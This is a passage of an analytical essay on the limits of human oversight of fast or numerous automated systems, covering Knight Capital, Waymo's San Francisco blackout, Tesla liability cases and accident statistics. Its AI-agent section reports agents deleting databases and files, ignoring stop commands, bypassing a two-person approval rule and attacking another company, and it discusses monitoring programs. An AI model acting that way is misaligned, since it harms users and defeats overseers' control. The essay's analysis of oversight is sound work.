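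Tesla is already giving its software more authority over drivers. In September 2026, *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15*, an article on the Tesla enthusiast site Teslarati, described Automatic Collision Evasion, which lets the driving software intervene while a person is driving manually. Such a feature has an advantage because software can react faster than a driver. But Tesla's software relies on cameras, and fog or glare can affect several of them at once. The Associated Press reports that American regulators are investigating crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. A false reading would be especially dangerous if it made the car swerve, because the driver might have less than a second to steer back.

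## Systems too fast or too numerous for people to check

An override is useless if the machine finishes acting before the operator can reach the control, or if the operator is busy with another machine's problem. More staff would not help with the first problem, because a program can delete a database before anyone watching can object. They would help, at added expense, when a fleet of driverless taxis sends requests that are each easy to answer but too many at once for the operators on duty.

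Training does not remove either limit. It might make each answer a few seconds faster, but even a perfectly alert operator who understands the system completely needs a moment to notice anything and can think about only one difficult case at a time. By contrast, a better operator might have avoided complacency or mode confusion.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

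Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg when the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect that an order had been filled.

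In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

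Knight's systems sent emails about the problem before any harm occurred. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, a group of staff received 97 emails that referred to the router and to the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second on average. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

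When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At their average rate, the faulty orders would have passed it in about a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or give automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one had come from.

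The technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. They reasonably suspected that code because it had gone into use that morning. But the new code had kept Power Peg from running, so removing it caused more servers to send runaway orders.

Knight is only partly an example of software acting too fast for people to control, though it is usually cited as one. Nobody could have checked 1,500 trades a second, so any check on individual orders had to be automatic. But 45 minutes was ample time to disconnect a router. The staff noticed the problem almost at once, then used nearly all of the time budget for a takeover trying to find the fault before they stopped the system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute that trading continued.

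The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, an engineer looking at a delayed screen would have had to decide alone to cut off a router that carried at least 1 per cent of American share trading. The SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. The speed of the software made the mistake expensive, but the firm could have prevented most of what went wrong by organising its work differently.

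### How requests become a backlog

The limit of number applies even when each case is slow and easy. Its basic measure is the operators' load:

load = requests per minute × minutes per request ÷ number of operators

A load of 0.5 means the average operator is busy half the time. At a load above 1, work arrives faster than the operators can finish it.

Take an invented fleet of 400 vehicles with 10 remote operators, who need one minute for each request.

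| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests per minute | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 67% | Operators keep up |
| 1.5 | 10 | 100% | No spare capacity, so any bunching leaves a queue |
| 3 | 20 | 200% | 10 answered each minute, and the backlog grows by 10 a minute |

If requests arrive at random, a vehicle in the top row waits an average of about 3 seconds for a free operator. A manager who looked only at ordinary days would think the fleet had enough operators, perhaps too many.

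In the bottom row, the backlog grows by 10 requests a minute at first, then more slowly, because a vehicle waiting for an answer sends no more requests. It levels off when about half the fleet is standing still. The other 200 vehicles then send 10 requests a minute, which is all the operators can answer, and each stalled vehicle waits about 19 minutes for its turn.

The company would need 30 operators to bring the load back to 67 per cent at the higher rate. On an ordinary day they would be busy 22 per cent of the time, and companies will be reluctant to employ the extra staff for a day that comes once a year.

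The most important assumption is that requests suddenly triple. When vehicles have unrelated problems, they request help at different times, so in a large fleet the peaks mostly even out. But a power cut or a flood gives all the vehicles in a district the same problem at once, and a larger fleet then only adds to the requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. Its remote operators respond to requests from the cars, then return to a shared pool to wait for the next one. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

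Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks an operator to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first lights failed at about noon and that its cars managed well for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and operators answered more slowly. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

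At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the others, people had to fetch it. Waymo said some of the cars were stuck in general congestion rather than at dark lights.

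The city held a hearing in March 2026. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which fits Waymo's figures. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative told the commission of a "small number of instances".

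Waymo also told the hearing that the surge had slowed its hotline for emergency crews. City officials complained that one response took almost an hour. So the overload both left cars in the road and delayed the people calling to have them moved.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when the service was new and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. As in the invented example, a safeguard that was manageable with a small fleet overwhelmed the staff of a large one.

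The published numbers are not enough to tell whether the explanation is complete. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, as of February. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer between noon and 5:55 p.m., and each answer had taken half a minute, requests would have averaged about 20 a minute, enough to occupy 10 operators. Either the requests came much closer together, or they took much longer to answer, or far fewer operators were available than the February figure suggests. Waymo sends each request only to staff with the right certification, and the rest of its fleet needed answers too.

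Outsiders cannot do the calculation properly because the companies keep secret how often remote operators help their vehicles. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven American companies for this figure for the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to provide it. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many operators it had for each car in service.

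California's regulators have asked questions about the power cut, but the explanation of its cause still comes largely from Waymo. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. On 14 August, their *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved its expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut, but the staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The approval therefore doesn't show that Waymo has solved the problem. The department has since barred the company's cars from freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, but that dispute is about how the cars drive rather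 than the power cut.

### Fewer questions or more operators

Waymo has made two changes, both of which seem sensible. An internal alert now goes off when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that managers can react sooner. Before the change, 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension, which is longer than Knight took to stop trading. Staff can also mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer questions.

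Reducing the number of requests usually cuts operators' workload by a smaller proportion, because software takes over the easy requests first. In the invented fleet, suppose that 16 of the 20 requests a minute are easy and take half a minute each, while the other 4 take three minutes each. If the vehicles learn to handle every easy case, the operators lose 80 per cent of their requests, but their load falls only from 200 to 120 per cent, so they are still overloaded and all their remaining cases are hard.

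Answering faster is risky too. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. The car did not reject the information, although companies say their cars reject unsafe advice. Giving operators more control makes each request take longer to handle. Tesla's remote staff can drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort, according to a company letter published by Markey's office. This could avoid a wait for a recovery crew, but the operator cannot answer other cars while driving.

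Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants robotaxi companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. Both made their case in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Koopman's demand is probably more useful, because a test would show how many operators are enough, whereas regulators would have to guess the number for a staffing rule. An earthquake could also cut the phone network, which would leave remote operators unable to help however many there were.

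Waymo's changes deal mainly with power cuts, and marking a blackout doesn't help cars caught in holiday crowds. In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The SEC criticised Knight for also responding too narrowly to an earlier failure. Ten months before its disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that fault but never asked more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any source.

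### AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or buying goods, often without a person approving each step. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases as they stood in June 2026. In 242 of them, the agent was working largely on its own between the times a person was involved.

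Some of these agents did their damage almost at once. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a production database (the live one a service depends on) and its backups in about nine seconds, so noticing quickly would have made little difference.

In other cases the harm was slow and nobody saw it. An agent made by Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have kept out. The faulty check went into more than 170 apps unnoticed, though a reviewer would have had plenty of time to read the code. Someone who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

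An agent built on a program called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. The user noticed in time but lacked a working control, so this was more a failure of override than of speed.

The databases contain only incidents that became public, and they include simple chatbots as well as agents that act alone. Wang and colleagues warn against using the counts to measure how common each failure is. The reports also don't record the interaction between person and agent consistently enough to give a typical delay. The cases do show that the delay can be too long, either because the action is over in seconds or because nobody looks for weeks.

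Large organisations have the same trouble. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

When a person must approve every step an agent takes, there can be too many steps to check. If the agent takes 20 steps a minute and a person needs 15 seconds to check each one, a minute of the agent's work requires five minutes of checking. The agent must then run at a fifth of its speed, or the person must approve most steps without checking them. A legal duty to have a person oversee the system does not reduce the time needed for checking.

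### What automatic safeguards leave for people to do

An automatic stop halts a system when some measurement crosses a threshold. Knight already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. If the firm had also connected its $2 million limit to the router, the faulty orders would probably have stopped within seconds. People would still have had to choose the threshold, which involves the usual trade-off with false alarms. They would also have had to find the fault and decide when it was safe to restart. These tasks suit people much better because none has to be finished in a second.

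Stopping an automated system works only if the system is safe when stopped. A router that stops sending orders inconveniences its customers, but a driverless taxi that stops in a junction blocks traffic. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars usually pull over if they cannot reach an operator in time. The office replied that this assumes the car can get off the road without the operator's advice.

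Rate limits slow a system down so that people have time to react. If staff need *t* minutes to notice a fault and stop the system, and the firm can bear a loss of *D*, the system must not be able to lose more than *D*/*t* a minute. A firm that needs 10 minutes and can bear $5 million has to hold losses to $500,000 a minute, about a twentieth of the rate at which Knight lost money. A limit this tight may also block legitimate orders on a busy morning, and someone has to decide when to lift it.

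For an AI agent, a delay on irreversible actions would often be enough. If deletions had taken effect only after an hour, and the agent had been unable to reach the backups, the database's owner would have had an hour to cancel. The recycle bin provides a similar delay on ordinary computers. But Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire section of a user's drive with a command that bypasses the bin. The delay therefore has to apply to every way the agent can take an irreversible action.

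A taxi company can limit requests to its operators by taking cars off the road. At three requests per vehicle per hour, the hypothetical fleet would have to shrink from 400 vehicles to about 133 to bring its 10 operators' workload back to 67 per cent. Waymo's suspension was an extreme version of this, and it came after the cars had stalled. Removing cars earlier means giving up fares based on a forecast, which is a decision for managers rather than operators.

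Sampling means that people check a random selection of the system's actions, usually afterwards. Tesla audits some of its help requests this way. Sampling works well for faults that repeat, but it is nearly worthless for those that need to happen only once to do serious harm. If reviewers had checked a random 1 per cent of Lovable's apps, they would have had about an 82 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 170 with a faulty login check, though they would also have had to spot the fault. A single disastrous deletion would have a 1 per cent chance of being picked, and the data would already be gone.

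*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, where developers study results over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. People doing systemic oversight are improving the system more than supervising it. Speed and volume mainly limit real-time oversight. Moving people to systemic oversight gives them work they can do well, as long as automatic safeguards contain the damage in the meantime.

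When a system is too fast or too numerous for people to check, the check is often a second program that watches the first. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A program could have done this simple arithmetic 1,500 times a second. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. A watching program therefore needs a way to stop the program it watches, and the watched program must not be able to bypass it. At Amazon in 2025, an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

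Programs that monitor other programs also create work. One that wrongly flagged one trade in 1,000 would have produced 4,000 alerts during Knight's 45 minutes, or about 89 a minute, too many for people to investigate. It would have to group the alerts or act on them without human approval. And if the monitor shares a data source or a mistaken assumption with the program it monitors, both may fail together, as the *Royal Majesty*'s two position estimates did.

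People still have to decide what the second program measures, test that it works, and respond when it finds something. At Knight, nobody was responsible for responding. The emails identified the problem 89 minutes before the market opened, and the SEC thought Knight could have prevented the loss by including them in its routine monitoring.

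## Who is blamed when the combination fails

The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital, not against the technician who had missed the eighth server. After many other accidents, newspapers, prosecutors or the company that built the system mostly blamed the person nearest the controls.

A moral crumple zone is an operator who takes the blame when a system that he or she had little control over fails. The term comes from *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), and refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Some organisations may do this on purpose, but she thinks it can also happen unintentionally.

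One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where more than a third of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps that were cooling the reactor. Managers had also tolerated clogged filters for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described problems throughout the organisation, but it too wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

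Elish's argument, which she develops mainly from Air France 447, has four steps:

1. Software, designers, managers and the operator share control of the system.
2. The rules do not share out responsibility in the same way. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this.
3. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of software. By that standard it works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.
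4. No certificate covers the pilot and the software working together. If the handover fails, the software has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only part left that can have malfunctioned.

The accidents in earlier sections support the first step of Elish's argument, but the third is too simple. The guidance she cites is for small aeroplanes, not airliners like the A330. In its safety assessment of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would act immediately against unwanted trim. So certification can include the operator, but as an assumption about behaviour. This correction probably helps her argument, because a crew that does not behave as the designers assumed then looks like the faulty part.

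Elish's conclusion describes a tendency, and investigators can resist it. The BEA's report on flight 447 covered the iced probes, the missing message and the training as well as the pilots. Elish complains that American news reports put most of this far below the pilots' mistakes. She limits her claim to public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside, so court cases test whether it applies there too.

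### Negligence and "many hands"

A person is negligent, roughly, if they take less care than a reasonable person would in the same position and someone is harmed as a result. The test that separates negligence from a moral crumple zone is what a careful operator would have done with the same displays, controls and time. A careful therapist in Tyler would probably also have pressed P on the Therac-25, so blaming the therapist would have made her a crumple zone. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk, and so took less care than a careful driver would have.

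An operator can be negligent and still be blamed unfairly, if the negligence is treated as the whole explanation. In Tempe, a careful operator would have put the phone away, but Uber had also given one person a monitoring job that people do badly and had switched off the car's own emergency braking.

In the problem of "many hands", so many people contribute to a failure that nobody can single out one of them as responsible. Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example in 1996, because its programmers and executives each had some part in the radiation overdoses. Elish thinks that in such cases operators become "crumple zones" that absorb the blame. A driver can be easier to blame for a crash than the hundreds of engineers who may each have contributed a little to it, because a camera in the cabin recorded what the driver did.

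Elish also uses the Therac-25 as an example of operators escaping blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. The operators also could not have known about the overdoses, except from patients who reported pain. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame when an accident becomes public before anyone has examined the software.

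### The Uber operator

Within two days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' supervised probation.

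This outcome fits Elish's description fairly well. The NTSB had criticised the company's supervision of its operators and found serious faults in its software, yet the only criminal conviction was the operator's. But an employee whose job is to watch the road can reasonably expect to be held responsible for looking at a phone instead. Her plea also ended the case before a trial, so no court decided how much of the fault was hers.

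### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, reached for it, ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's commentary. The jury set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. To award punitive damages, it had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

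The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had left out three safeguards. The car let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not suited to, checked for hands on the wheel instead of eyes on the road, and did not brake for the parked car.

Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, called McGee the sole cause of the crash. Its best argument is that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. Tesla also stresses McGee's admission that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. This argument is weaker, because the plaintiffs' case was that Autopilot encouraged him not to pay attention. Still, nobody can be sure that stricter monitoring would have kept him from reaching for his phone.

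In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had by then settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits. Tesla has appealed the Benavides verdict to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue there that Tesla misled McGee about the car's safety. Martha Avila's family is also suing Tesla, over the crash in Katy, and alleges that the driver-assistance design was defective (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The driver in that crash also had his foot on the accelerator, so the appeal may affect the family's case.

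If the verdict stands, it will be evidence against a strong version of Elish's argument, because the jury gave the manufacturer a third of the fault even though the driver was visibly reckless. But the percentages are one jury's moral judgement of one case, and another jury might have split the fault differently.

### Air France 447 in court

The pilots of flight 447 died, so no court could try them, but Air France and Airbus blamed pilot error when defending themselves against manslaughter charges. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found carelessness and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (Estado de Minas, 2025). The acquittal left their civil liability in place (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*).

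Prosecutors had asked for that acquittal but then appealed it and called for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and called them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). The court found that Airbus had underestimated the problem with the probes and not properly informed the airlines' crews. It faulted Air France for failing to train its pilots and keep them informed.

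The two courts seem to have disagreed mainly about causation. The presiding judge in 2026 said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. If poor training makes a wrong response likely, the wrong response is how that training causes harm, and the company cannot offer it as an alternative explanation. This reasoning is persuasive, and it would apply to many of the accidents in earlier sections.

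The appeal court also said that nothing could be held against the pilots. It may be right that they did all their training allowed. Its view that the two companies were "solely" responsible is harder to accept as an account of what caused the crash, because the BEA compared reports from other crews whose probes had iced, and those crews did not seriously depart from their flight paths. The copilot's persistent nose-up commands were part of the cause, even if he was not to blame for them. Regulators had also known about the icing. Blaming only the two companies simplifies shared control, as blaming only the operators does.

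Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, a trivial sum for either. Both said they would appeal again, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died in the crash, told the agency he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time. The same complaint is behind the phrase "many hands", since a court can convict a company while no person is held responsible for what it did.

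### The case for holding operators responsible

In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB named the drunk driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It listed Ford's speed management, which let her drive about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, only as a contributing factor. BlueCruise did not cause her drinking, and few people would hesitate to blame her if she had done the same in a car without automation.

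Personal liability also gives operators a reason to take care. Much of the risk from an inattentive driver falls on other people, and the prospect of a court case may be one of the few things that make a driver consider that risk. Research on car insurance offers some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. Several American states adopted no-fault rules, which limit drivers' right to sue one another after a crash. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that these rules increased road deaths. David Loughran's 2001 study for the research institute RAND found no such effect on accidents. Neither study looked at automated cars, and drivers in no-fault states can still be prosecuted.

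Fear of liability can only influence choices that operators know they are making. It might persuade a driver to leave the phone in a bag, but it would not have helped the helmsman of the *John S. McCain* work out which console controlled the steering.

Manufacturers argue that blaming them also does harm. Tesla claims in its motion that the Benavides verdict will lead companies to abandon safety features, since any feature may embolden a few reckless drivers. A manufacturers' association supports its appeal (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Abandoning emergency braking would be a serious loss, because it reduces crashes. Losing systems that steer while the driver watches would matter less, because Cicchino found no lower crash rate in cars that had them. Companies could also respond to the verdict by adding safeguards, since the plaintiffs complained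 mainly about those Tesla had left out.

### Hindsight, and explaining without excusing

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to predict than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it had ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not told, even when asked to answer as if they did not know.

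Hindsight bias can determine who is judged negligent. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave people the same evidence about a city's flood risk. Of those deciding in advance, 24 per cent thought a precaution was worth its cost. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Warning people about hindsight bias made little difference.

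Anyone who reads the transcript of flight 447 already knows that the aircraft has stalled, so the stall warning stands out. The pilots heard it among other alarms and had just learned not to trust their speed readings. Hindsight can also distort judgments of companies. The appeal judge called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", but Airbus and Air France had seen earlier icing incidents end safely. The best protection is probably to compare the accused with others who faced the same situation and had no accident, as the BEA did with other crews, because this doesn't require anyone to disregard the known outcome.

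The safety researcher Sidney Dekker separates explaining an action from excusing it. To explain an action, an investigator reconstructs what the operator knew, could see and was trying to do, until the action makes sense from the operator's position. Excusing it means deciding that the operator does not deserve blame, which is a moral or legal judgement. An investigator can explain that the San Antonio driver kept looking at his map because, in his long experience, the car had coped, without deciding whether he should have kept looking.

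Explaining an action and blaming someone for it are not completely independent. There is little to blame if almost anyone would have done the same, as with the Therac-25 therapist, but a good deal if the operator had had several drinks. Dekker's distinction between explanation and judgment is therefore most useful for ordering the work, so that investigators find out why the action made sense to the operator before anybody judges it.

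### Passing hard decisions down

Organisations can also decide in advance who will take the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws six neglected lessons for AI developers from past disasters. In one of them, "Kick the Can", designers leave the difficult decisions to operators or users, so that a bad outcome looks like misuse or a failure to follow procedure.

In one example, a medical chatbot recommends an unsafe medicine. The nurse whose job is now to check the chatbot takes the blame for missing the error, although the nurse may not have had the information needed to catch it. The organisation has relied on the nurse's professional judgement instead of analysing for itself whether the tool suits the work. The chatbot's provider can disclaim responsibility for what happens after the sale.

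Even before software existed, early factory owners and machine designers blamed injuries on workers' misuse of machines. Kroll and colleagues quote a different approach from 1915, a design principle that if safety depends on some action by the operator, the machine should physically prevent the operator from continuing until they have done it.

Their account is a synthesis of well-known disasters, so it cannot show how often organisations do this or whether they mean to. They also count flight 447 as an example of operators taking the blame, but that fits the early press coverage much better than the 2026 ruling. Leaving a task to the operator is not always an evasion, because people are sometimes better at it. A fairer test is whether the organisation also gave the operator the information, time and controls the task requires. Ford left drivers to deal with stationary vehicles but did not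 mention the 65 mph cut-off in the manual, so it fails at least part of this test. According to Elish, Google instead changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a person in difficult moments.

### Effects on reporting and redesign

Many safety researchers fear that blame makes operators hide their mistakes. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with strong safety records that investigate failures mainly to improve the system, an approach often called "no blame", but they give no figures for its effect. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that aviation staff could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The law also made reporting compulsory, so less fear explains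 only part of the increase, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer.

Reports help only if someone with authority acts on them. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold was risky. Kroll and colleagues use the case to argue that letting people object is not enough if managers can ignore them.

There is less evidence that blaming operators prevents redesign. The NTSB put the Philadelphia driver's failure first and still asked Ford for design changes. After flight 447, AP reports, regulators changed the rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training, mostly long before any court convicted the companies. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each test car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the company, so the threat of blame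 may have contributed to these changes, as may the publicity or the wish to stay in business.

After a crash, a driver who fears prosecution has a strong incentive to say that the car was in control, which a manufacturer that fears a lawsuit has a strong incentive to deny. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes and to record when the automation was available, which alerts it gave and which faults it had. These records would make investigators less dependent on what the driver and the manufacturer say.

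## What accident records can and cannot prove

Even complete records of individual crashes would not show how often such crashes happen, or whether people make automated systems safer on balance. Researchers would also need data on the trips where nothing went wrong, which accident investigators rarely see.

### What one accident can establish

A single accident is enough to prove that a particular chain of events is possible. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. One of the three units that supply flight data to its computers began sending false values, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt, many because the sudden drop threw them around the cabin.

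The aircraft had three units so that its computers could detect a faulty one. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) explains why this failed. The computers compared three measurements of the angle of attack. If one of the first two differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The algorithm could not handle a second false spike 1.2 seconds after the first.

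Investigators established this part of the chain of events firmly enough for Airbus to redesign the algorithm, but they never learned why the unit produced the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes their conclusion that the cause was probably a "rare type of internal or external trigger event". In an interim report, the ATSB described two other flights on which a unit had malfunctioned in a similar way without causing an in-flight upset. So the faulty unit alone was not enough to cause the accident.

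The final report could give a rough estimate of frequency only because the total flying hours had been counted. This was the only known pitch-down from the flaw in more than 28 million hours on the A330 and the similar A340. If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, one event in 28 million hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

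### The missing denominator

Accident files suffer from selection bias, which means that the way cases get into a collection distorts what the collection seems to show. A case usually enters the files because it ended in a loss. Suppose an automated system develops a problem. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Loss | No loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator intervened** | On file: the intervention failed or did harm | A save, or an intervention nobody needed; seldom on file |
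| **Operator did not intervene** | On file: the operator missed the problem or could not act | The automation coped, or everyone was lucky; hardly ever on file |

Accident records leave out the cases that ended safely, and counting those cases can reverse the conclusion. Two hypothetical fleets could have identical accident records, each listing 80 losses after an intervention and 20 without one.

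| | Losses on file | Fleet A: no loss | Fleet A: loss rate | Fleet B: no loss | Fleet B: loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 80 | 7,920 | 1% | 720 | 10% |
| Did not intervene | 20 | 180 | 10% | 1,980 | 1% |

In fleet A the loss rate is ten times lower with an intervention than without one, and in fleet B it is ten times higher. Someone with only the accident files could not tell the fleets apart, and might conclude that operators cause 80 per cent of losses in both.

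Even the full table would not fully settle whether interventions help. Operators tend to step in when things look bad, so interventions could have a higher loss rate even if every one of them helped. A fair comparison needs problems of similar difficulty, with and without intervention.

Investigators have found human error in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) says this figure led to more automation and stricter procedures. But the figure is drawn only from accidents, so it does not show how often human operators prevent them and is not a reason to remove those operators.

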